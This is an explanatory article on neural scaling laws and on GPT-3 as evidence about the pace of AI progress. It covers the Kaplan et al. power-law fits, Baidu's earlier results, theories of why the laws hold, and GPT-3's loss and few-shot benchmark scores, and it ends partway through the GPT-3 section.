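# Neural Scaling Laws and GPT-3 as Evidence About the Pace of AI Progress

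## Language models, training loss and what researchers expected before 2020

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict a neural network's error from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the amount of computation used to train it. The best known come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020), which reported that the error of OpenAI's language models fell along a smooth curve as all three grew. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Its error was close to what the curve predicted, and it could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. People who try to forecast AI have disagreed ever since about how much these two results should have changed their forecasts, and about whether the curve or the model's output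 was the better evidence.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the models of Kaplan and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest across the other tokens. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A training program runs the network over a large amount of text, compares its output with the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text or specify what task the network should learn.

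Researchers score language models by their cross-entropy loss, usually just called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 nats using the natural logarithm, or 3.3 bits using base 2. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69 nats, at 0.01 it would be 4.6 nats, and at 1 it would be zero. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats on every token. Researchers report the average loss over a large body of text that they kept out of training.

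A language model can improve in an important way while its average loss barely changes. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen compares two models, one that picks "he" or "she" at random to match a name and one that always picks correctly. A reader would notice the difference at once, but it amounts to less than 0.02 bits per character because pronouns that depend on a name make up so little of the text.

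Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For networks of this type, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the adjustments. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day (PF-day), the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. In a typical run, Kaplan and colleagues trained for 250,000 steps on 512 passages per step, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of about 131 billion tokens. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the paper, that takes about 14 PF-days.

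### What a power law looks like

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For example, if ten times the compute always cuts the loss by 11 percent, close to the rate in the 2020 experiments, a hypothetical loss of 4 nats at 1 PF-day would fall to 3.56 nats at 10 PF-days.

| Training compute (PF-days) | Loss (nats) | Gain on the row above |
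|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | |
| 10 | 3.57 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 0.31 |

On ordinary axes, these points make a curve that drops steeply and then runs almost flat. The first 9 extra PF-days lower the loss by 0.43 nats, and the last 9,000 lower it by 0.31. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, the same five points lie on a straight line, because log(loss) = log 4 − 0.05 × log(compute). The slope of that line is the exponent of the power law.

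Both pictures are correct, and much of the argument before and after 2020 depends on which one a person had in mind. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. That percentage is small, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend at the top of their range, but added that the curve must flatten at some point before the loss reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable even to people, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts human loss at around 0.7 bits per character.

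### The strong and the weak scaling hypothesis

A scaling law is a statement about loss. The scaling hypothesis is a much larger claim, about intelligence, and it comes in two strengths.

The strong form of the scaling hypothesis holds that size is nearly enough. Once researchers have a network design that is easy to enlarge, they can train bigger versions on more, and more varied, data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to predict all that data well. In the weak form, scale still matters a great deal, but researchers must first invent the right components, such as long-term memory or exploration. The scarce input is therefore money for compute under the strong form and ideas under the weak form. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* ascribes the strong form to OpenAI, particularly Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and the weak form to DeepMind, Google's AI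 laboratory in London. This is an outsider's reading of both organisations, but it is a plausible explanation of why DeepMind, which had more money and chips, did not build GPT-3 first.

"Weak" and "strong" have another meaning in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* by Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024). They define the weak scaling hypothesis as the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, and the strong one as the claim that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that experiments could refute only the weak hypothesis. Branwen's definitions, rather than these, distinguish the laboratories' research plans in 2020.

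### Compute as a trend

The most quoted number in the field before 2020 was a doubling time of 3.4 months, from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018). Its researchers estimated the training compute of well-known systems from 2012 onwards and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled at that rate, growing more than 300,000 times. Doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, would have given a factor of 7. The series began with AlexNet, a 2012 image recogniser that took about 0.006 PF-days, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself and took nearly 2,000.

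For most of these systems, the researchers counted operations directly from the published design. For the rest, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and an assumed rate of use. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough for a trend this steep. Under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, they attributed most of the growth to people finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and less of it to better chips.

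This trend was in compute, an input to AI systems. The post said only in general terms that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" within many existing domains, and it gave no curve to support this. The post also cautioned against confidence that the growth would stop soon, but said that past trends could not show how long it would last.

Two months later, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at such a rate would quickly become unaffordable. In July 2019 Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, told a conference that the largest experiments were already near the limit of what companies like his could pay for. According to VentureBeat (2019), he said that adding compute still brought gains, but that nobody could keep up a tenfold increase every year.

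He was right about the pace. A later note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, reports that the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, while the old trend implied about ten. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice the compute DeepMind had already used for AlphaGo Zero, so the result did not depend on the steep trend continuing.

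### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for relying on compute appeared in March 2019 in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Drawing on seventy years of AI research, Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In Sutton's account, this is satisfying and helps in the short run, but progress then stalls, and general methods that can use more computation overtake this approach.

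His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode chess knowledge. Search succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. This pattern occurs because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a research project that treats the available compute as fixed will seem clever for a few years and then wasteful.

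Sutton's essay is only suggestive evidence. He chose his cases already knowing how they had turned out, did not count the general methods that failed to scale, and gave no figures that a later result could contradict. The essay is also consistent with the weak scaling hypothesis. Self-play and convolution, the design behind modern image recognition, are general methods, but researchers had to invent them before they could scale them up. A reader could therefore accept Sutton's whole argument and still think that the next step required a new idea rather than a bigger GPT-2.

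### GPT-2 and its reception

GPT-2 had come out a month before, on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (1.5 billion) and more than ten times the data (8 million web pages). GPT-2 set records on several tests without being trained specifically for them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7 percent, against a previous best of 63.7 percent and a human score above 92 percent. It fell well short of specialised systems at summarising, translating and answering questions. It could also write a page of coherent prose, though OpenAI had hand-picked the samples and reported that it took a few tries to get a good one. OpenAI also noted errors, such as descriptions of fires burning under water. Its researchers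 expected more compute and data to bring further gains.

OpenAI also withheld the full model for fear of misuse, and that decision dominated the discussion. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported that every layperson he had spoken to was astonished, while academic specialists in language processing were largely negative. The specialists said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. The trade site Packt Hub collected similar complaints, including one from Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, that OpenAI was hyping an approach other groups were already pursuing. Howard agreed that there was no real algorithmic leap, but thought that specialists who dismissed the model for that reason had missed the point.

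The specialists were right that only GPT-2's scale was new. Within months, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model of the same type and size, for an estimated $25,000. This implied that scale had produced the improvement, but few of the critics seem to have drawn that conclusion. The announcement did not make it obvious, since it presented samples and test scores for only one model. Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the announcement, also co-wrote the scaling-law paper eleven months later.

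### Why many expected bigger models to stop paying off

Some doubts about scale concerned its returns. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, called the relation between a model's size and its performance logarithmic at best, so that steady gains require exponentially larger models. They pointed to an image-recognition experiment at Facebook with up to 3.5 billion pictures, in which accuracy rose by the same amount each time the number of pictures grew by the same factor. In their view, further investment still improved results, but at a falling rate, and they left open whether a saturation point existed. The table above shows this pattern on ordinary axes, and the evidence for it was sound.

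Other researchers doubted that the method could go much further, whatever the budget. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) concluded from 25 years of research papers that the era of deep learning might be ending. In January 2020, the month the scaling-law paper appeared, the computer scientist Verena Rieser spoke of "a general feeling of plateau" in the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?*. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook told the same reporter that more data and compute had brought impressive advances, but that this approach did not suit every problem.

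These are the views of individuals, some of whom journalists chose for an article about a slowdown, so they do not show how much of the field agreed. Even Branwen, who was sympathetic to scaling, admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the large models of 2019 and early 2020 had led him to think the curves were beginning to bend. He had expected further growth to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

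A smooth loss curve is direct evidence about whether the trend will bend. It doesn't show whether anyone can afford the next hundredfold increase in scale, and it reveals little about what such networks learn, which was Marcus's complaint. So the doubts survived the results of 2020, and the same mathematics could even support them. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), published two months after GPT-3, plotted error against compute for image classifiers on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line, just as the OpenAI researchers had done for language. Thompson and colleagues estimated that compute grows with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error takes about 500 times the compute (130 to 15,000 times within their margin of error). Kaplan and colleagues had expected larger models to do better because of a line of this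 shape, but Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along theirs was unsustainable.

### From the scaling laws to ChatGPT

The main events of the next three years, in order:

- **January 2020.** OpenAI researchers published the scaling laws for language models.
- **May 2020.** OpenAI announced GPT-3.
- **June 2020.** OpenAI opened a commercial interface to GPT-3, and selected outsiders could try it on prompts of their own.
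- **March 2022.** Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall", which he later described in Fortune (2025) as his first public statement of doubt about scaling. In the same month DeepMind reported, with a model named Chinchilla, that laboratories had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.
- **April 2022.** Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters.
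- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

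## The 2020 experiments that measured scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues studied how a language model's loss depends on the size of the network, the amount of training text, the compute spent on training, and various design choices. They trained many series of models, changing one of these factors in each series while keeping the others fixed or plentiful enough not to limit performance.

Almost all the models were Transformers, a network design from 2017 in which the prediction at each position can draw on all the earlier tokens in the passage. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, limited to links that had earned at least three points from other users. The collection contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and the researchers held back 660 million tokens for testing. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from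 22 million tokens to nearly the full 23 billion.

The count of 768 leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. By the paper's formula for size, a model with a single layer eight numbers wide would have 768 parameters, and its embedding table would add about 400,000. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out because the loss followed a much cleaner line without it. This greatly reduces the parameter count of small models but barely changes that of a model with a billion parameters.

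### The three laws

For model size, the researchers trained each network on the full dataset until its loss had nearly stopped falling. Writing N for the number of parameters, they could fit the results with

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

which gives about 2.3 nats at 1.5 billion parameters. (The large constant has no meaning of its own, because it depends on how one cuts text into tokens.) For data, they took one design with about 700 million parameters, trained it on smaller and smaller subsets of the text, and stopped each run when the test loss ceased to improve. The exponent was 0.095. For compute, they looked for the model with the lowest loss after a given number of operations, corrected for the compute that a run wastes when it processes too much text in each step, and found an exponent of 0.050.

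| What grows | Exponent | Doubling it multiplies loss by | Ten times as much cuts loss by | Factor needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.95 | 16% | about 9,000 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.94 | 20% | about 1,500 |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 0.97 | 11% | about 1,000,000 |

All the results in the table follow from the exponents. For example, 2^−0.076 is 0.95, and the million in the last row is 2^20, the solution of x^−0.05 = 1/2. That last figure is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Without the correction for step size, the same experiments gave an exponent of 0.057, which means halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute.

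The fits held over about eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and a little more than two in data. Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether the laws were consistent with each other. They wrote a formula for the loss as a function of model size and training time, and worked out the best split between the two for a fixed amount of compute. This let them derive a compute exponent from the other measurements, and they got 0.054, compared with the measured 0.050. When they tested the same models on books and Wikipedia, which they had not trained on, the loss was somewhat higher but fell with model size at nearly the same rate.

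The curve is very regular, but its returns diminish slightly faster than the sceptics of 2019 had claimed. Under the logarithmic relation that Schwartz and colleagues had in mind, each tenfold increase would lower the loss by the same number of nats. Kaplan and colleagues tried logarithmic fits but found that the data matched power laws much better, and under a power law each tenfold increase lowers the loss by fewer nats than the one before.

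### Why compute looked like the main lever

Within the Transformer family, design hardly affected the loss, though the researchers had expected it to matter. They held the number of parameters fixed while trading depth against width and varying the number of attention heads (the parts that look back at earlier tokens) and the size of the layers between them. These changes moved the loss by a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. Only networks with a single layer or extreme proportions clearly departed from the trend.

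With an exponent of 0.050, a laboratory that picked a mediocre shape could make up that 3 percent of loss with about 1.8 times the compute, a small factor next to the hundred-million-fold range of compute in the experiments. If the right shape had changed unpredictably with scale, every larger model would have needed a new search for a design, and investing in larger models would have been much riskier.

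Data did not look like the obstacle either, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Larger models reached any given loss after seeing fewer tokens. The best use of ten times the compute was to train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. Training a model until it stopped improving also wasted compute. A model 2.7 times as large, stopped when its loss was still about 10 percent above the value it would eventually reach, achieved the same loss with 65 percent less compute than the usual practice.

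The low exponent complicates this argument because it also makes good ideas valuable. A change in method that lowers the loss by 10 percent at a given amount of compute has the same effect as using about eight times the compute. The paper found that at least one design choice did matter. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and carries a running memory, matched Transformers on the early tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones. The experiments showed that the Transformer, itself an invention, scaled well over a wide range of shapes. They are weaker evidence that inventions had stopped mattering, and someone who believes the weak scaling hypothesis could accept all of these results.

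### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own formulas could not all hold indefinitely. The most compute-efficient run trains on about 40 billion tokens at 1 PF-day, and that number grows as only the 0.26 power of compute. With data growing this slowly, the data law allows the loss to fall only as roughly the −0.03 power of compute, but the compute law predicts that it falls as the −0.05 power. On logarithmic axes these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross, and beyond the crossing the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

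The researchers put the crossing at roughly 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. That margin seems about right, since putting the paper's rounded constants into the two formulas gives a crossing nearer 10^5 PF-days, at about 1.5 nats. By the researchers' own figures, the crossing was a little under three orders of magnitude beyond their largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and took about 14 PF-days in a typical run, though they described it as many orders of magnitude away.

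They speculated that a model the size of the one at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in written language, so that 1.7 nats per token was the unpredictability of language itself. A token in their dataset averages 4.3 characters, so 1.7 nats is about 0.57 bits per character, a little below the 0.7 bits that Branwen gives for people. If they were right, language models would improve until they predicted text about as well as people do, then level off.

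Kaplan and colleagues were frank about other weaknesses. They had no solid theory for any of the laws, and said that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. The fit was poor for the smallest datasets, and they might have failed to tune some setting that affected the scaling. They also thought that a smooth loss could hide qualitative changes in what a model can do, much as the steady growth of an economy gives no hint of the particular technologies behind it. (Whether falling loss brings new abilities is a separate question with its own evidence.)

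### Baidu's earlier result

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) had already done much of this at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they fitted power laws to four kinds of task, using about fifty years of processor time. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, searched for the best model at each size, and plotted its error. Kaplan and colleagues called the paper perhaps the closest work to their own, though it is much less well known than OpenAI's.

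Error fell as a power of the amount of data in every case. The exponent was about 0.07 for models that predict words, 0.09 for models that predict characters, 0.13 for translation and about 0.3 for recognising speech and images. Two different network designs gave almost the same exponent for predicting words. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design reduces error at every dataset size without raising the exponent. Laboratories could therefore compare designs on small datasets with little computation, and estimate in advance the resources needed to reach a given accuracy.

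When the language models drifted off the line on the larger subsets, the team took this as a sign of bad settings and tuned further, which usually closed much of the gap. They were probably right, since larger models are harder to train. But researchers who tune hardest where a point misses the line will get a straighter line than they otherwise would, so the practice deserves some suspicion.

The two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether data must grow faster or slower than model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model eight times larger needs about five times the text to avoid overfitting, which is when a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and does worse on new text. At Baidu, the size of the best word model grew with about the 0.7 power of the data, so a model eight times larger corresponds to about twenty times the data.

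The OpenAI researchers mentioned this conflict but did not explain it. The teams had used different networks and asked slightly different questions. One asked how much text a given model needs, and the other asked which model does best on a given body of text. Kaplan and colleagues also used dropout, which discourages overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, while the Baidu team removed such protections.

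The 2020 advice on how to divide a large run's compute between model size and data did not last. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that data should grow about as fast as the model. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reported in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that they could reproduce the gap between the 2020 and 2022 results by including or excluding the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out to get a cleaner line.

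### Images, video and mathematics

The January 2020 experiments did not show which of their results depended on language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) answered that question in October, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, by training the same type of network on other material: about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, images paired with captions, and automatically generated mathematics problems. The network predicts an image one colour value at a time, much as it predicts the words of a sentence.

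They needed one change to the formula. In most of these domains the loss visibly levelled off, so they fitted a power law plus a constant:

loss = floor + (constant / compute)^exponent

The floor, which they called the irreducible loss, is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. If the network could in principle learn the data perfectly, the floor would be the randomness of the data itself, and the loss above the floor would measure what the model has yet to learn.

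| Domain | Compute exponent | Fitted floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | none found |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The loss above the floor followed a straight line on logarithmic axes in every domain, even when very little of it remained. Henighan and colleagues also checked a thousand individual images and found that the loss on almost every one followed the same kind of curve, so the smoothness was not just an effect of averaging. For images of 8 × 8 pixels, a model with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of a floor of about 600. The best model size grew as about the 0.7 power of compute in all the domains, which surprised the researchers.

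Image and mathematics models worked best when they were much deeper and narrower than language models, with a ratio of width to depth at least ten times smaller. It is therefore safest to apply the earlier finding that a model's shape hardly matters only to language. Within each domain, though, a good shape continued to work well as models grew.

The floor is also harder to interpret than the formula implies. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so the true randomness is zero, but the fits gave a floor of 0.14 nats for compute and 0.28 for model size. Part of that floor is probably failure to generalise, because the test problems were harder than the ones in training. Scaling can also remain useful near the floor. When the image models were retrained to classify photographs, larger ones kept improving after their loss at generating images had nearly levelled off.

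Even with results from GPT-3, the team could not estimate a floor for the language loss. The language exponent in the table therefore describes the whole loss, while the others describe only the part above the floor. For this reason, the table doesn't show that language scales four times more slowly than small images.

Henighan and colleagues found the January contradiction again in low-resolution images and offered a less dramatic explanation, which they called a plausible hypothesis but did not test. In a single pass through the data, models do not learn everything they could from each example, but larger models come closer. As models grow, this inefficiency shrinks, and once it is gone the compute curve should bend and join the data curve. On this account, the crossing marks the point where larger models stop gaining from more efficient training, and they have not necessarily learned all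 there is to learn. The best balance between model size and data might also change there.

### Why power laws arise

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which Jared Kaplan co-wrote, gave the best-developed explanation in the years just after 2020. It treats each training example as a point in a space. The model guesses the answer at a new point from nearby examples, so its error depends on how far away they are. Halving the typical gap takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The gap therefore shrinks as the number of examples to the power −1/d. For smooth problems, the exponent for the error is a multiple of this, about −4/d for networks that join up their examples with straight segments.

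This explains why exponents are small, since complicated data has many dimensions. It also fits Baidu's finding that changing a model's design shifts the line without changing its slope, because the number of dimensions is a property of the data. Bahri and colleagues found support for this in image experiments, where merging the categories into broader ones did not change the exponent, but changing the images or adding noise did. The formula 4/d matched the measured exponents well when one network learned to imitate another and the researchers could set d, but the match was much less clear on standard image datasets.

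The theory is hard to test for language. An exponent of 0.095 would imply about 42 dimensions, but that number explains nothing until someone measures it independently. Text is also made of separate symbols, so it may not form the smooth space that the theory assumes.

The same paper describes a second regime, in which data is plentiful and model size is the limiting factor. More data then only reduces sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples. The exponent is therefore 1 for any network or dataset. The loss quickly approaches a plateau that only a larger model can lower, so the experimenters had to scale model and data together.

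Another family of theories starts from power laws in the data. Word frequencies in a language follow one (Zipf's law), and Barkeshli and colleagues list many papers that derive a power-law loss from such patterns in simplified models. One version, by Michaud and colleagues, assumes a model learns a long list of separate skills, starting with the most common. If the k-th skill comes up with frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), a model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, which together come up with frequency proportional to n^−a. The loss then follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each skill in a single jump.

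Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. They built random networks of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, generated sequences by walking from point to point at random, and trained small Transformers to predict the next step. Neither the networks nor the walks had any power law, but the loss still fell as a power of both model size and data. A power law fitted much better than exponential decay, the alternative they tried. The exponents averaged about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data, far steeper than the 2020 values for language.

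The researchers then trained models on increasingly simplified imitations of real text. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. So the structure of the data affects how steep the curve is, but the power law itself may come from a more general, still unidentified property of learning to predict sequences.

### What a theory would add

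Planners used the scaling laws without waiting for an explanation of why they held. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) compares machine learning practice to astronomy before Kepler, when people had no laws for predicting what they would observe. The 2020 results resemble Kepler's laws, which predicted the motions of the planets for decades before Newton explained them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still says that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining it.

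Extrapolation is risky because two formulas can fit the same measurements and still predict different losses at larger scales. The hypothetical power law used earlier starts at 4 nats and falls with the 0.05 power of compute. Between 1 and 100 PF-days, a different curve with a floor at 1.5 nats stays within 0.02 nats of it, which is about how much the loss varied in the OpenAI experiments when only the random starting point changed. At a million PF-days, the curves are 0.25 nats apart, and the power law reaches the floored curve's loss with a tenth of the compute. The 2020 compute measurements covered eight orders of magnitude, which leaves much less room for this kind of error than the data law's range of a little over two.

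Barkeshli and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Leaving the floor out of the fit can make an exponent appear less than half its true size. A theory that determined the floor, or gave its value for a known source of text, would settle which curve to extend. It would also show which changes to the data or training method leave the exponent unaffected, and where a scaling law must stop holding.

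Without a theory, extrapolation is justified by successful predictions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law plus a floor to the losses of small models, the smallest trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this formula to predict its final loss, and the prediction was accurate. This is good evidence for the formula, although it comes from one company that had worked to make its training methods behave predictably at different scales.

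In early 2020, researchers had only a trend fitted to language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported the trend and warned that it would fail at around 10^4 PF-days of training compute. Henighan and colleagues write that the scaling laws were part of the motivation for GPT-3, which used 3,640 PF-days, within a factor of three of that point.

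## GPT-3: the tests, the prediction it met and the public demonstrations

OpenAI derived its January formulas from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, has 175 billion. As evidence, it added a point to the loss curve far beyond the earlier ones and gave people a working system to test and, a little later, play with. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported the loss and a long list of test scores. The scaling-law paper's ten authors were all among the GPT-3 paper's 31, so the people who checked the prediction had also made it.

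### A new point on the curve

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to test whether the loss would keep following a power law and whether scores on ordinary language tasks would improve as it fell. The second-largest model had 13 billion parameters. The models used GPT-2's design, except that some layers look back at only part of the earlier text. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60 percent from a filtered crawl of the web, 22 percent from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

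The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives an estimate of GPT-3's training compute. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the total is 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,650 PF-days, which is close to the usual figure of 3,640.

The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, with C in PF-days, is

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

For GPT-3, the fraction in brackets is about 85,000, and the formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats. For 14 PF-days, the compute used in a typical run of the January paper's largest model, it gives 2.33 nats. The paper therefore implied that 260 times the compute would lower the loss by 0.57 nats. This would raise the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token from about 10 percent to about 17 percent.

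Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for all eight models and for six much smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. They drew a power law along the lower edge of these curves, 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is compute in PF-days. It gives a loss of 1.73 nats at 3,640 PF-days. After extending the trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute, they reported "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law, though they also wrote that one could perhaps detect a slight bend.

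The agreement between 1.76 and 1.73 is less close than it appears. The 1.73 comes from a fitted line, and GPT-3's own loss may differ slightly from it. The two papers also measured loss on different text, and GPT-3 had a context of 2,048 tokens, compared with 1,024 for the January models, which makes the next token easier to predict. The January formula also leaves out the compute that a real run wastes, so the fair prediction for GPT-3 is a little higher than 1.76.

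Even a loose match rules out the view that returns were about to stop, because the loss would then have stayed near 2.33. The match doesn't show whether the trend continues much further. A curve with the same height and slope as the formula at 14 PF-days, but with a floor at 1 nat, would have given 1.82 for GPT-3. That is only 0.06 nats above the formula's prediction, a gap the change of text alone could easily produce.

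The Penn Tree Bank, a test collection that predates the modern internet, gives a cleaner comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Brown and colleagues dropped several other language-modelling tests they had planned to use because the text was in GPT-3's training data. On the Penn Tree Bank, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, against 35.8 for GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss per word fell from 3.58 to 3.02 nats.

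Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the January paper, had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and Brown and colleagues credit them with using the scaling laws to guide decisions about GPT-3's size and training data. Consistent with this, GPT-3 has more than a hundred times the parameters of the largest January model but trained on little more than twice the text of a typical January run (300 billion tokens against 131 billion). DeepMind's 2022 results imply that the same compute would have achieved a lower loss with a smaller model and more text.

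### Giving a model a task in its prompt

In 2020, the usual way to make a language model perform a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put the task into the text it had to continue.

In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit into the model's 2,048-token limit, usually between 10 and 100. The model then continues the text after the last, unanswered item. The researchers called this use of the prompt in-context learning. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option.

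| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
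| ARC, harder set (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| RACE (secondary-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for CoQA and QuAC, which are F1 scores and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The earlier TriviaQA record belonged to a system that had trained on the task and could search 21 million documents. GPT-3 beat it using only the information stored in its parameters. On RACE, GPT-3 scored about half as high as the best specialised system.

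Of the tests in the paper, LAMBADA comes closest to testing a disagreement about whether larger models would keep improving. Other researchers had noted that doubling the size of the leading model raised the LAMBADA score by only 1.5 percent, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". A model with 17 billion parameters held the record at 68 percent. GPT-3 scored 76 percent without any examples in the prompt and 86.4 percent with examples in a fill-in-the-blank format.

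Both scale and the format of the prompt contributed to that last figure. A standard language model gets no indication that the missing text is exactly one word long, but the examples in the prompt show this. With the same kind of prompt, the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters also beat the record-holder, which was six times its size. But the format helped only if the model was large enough. It lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 percent and raised GPT-3's by about 10 percent.

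Brown and colleagues also found that pattern in the average over 42 tests. The few-shot score rose faster with model size than the zero-shot score did, which suggests that larger models make better use of examples. They warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

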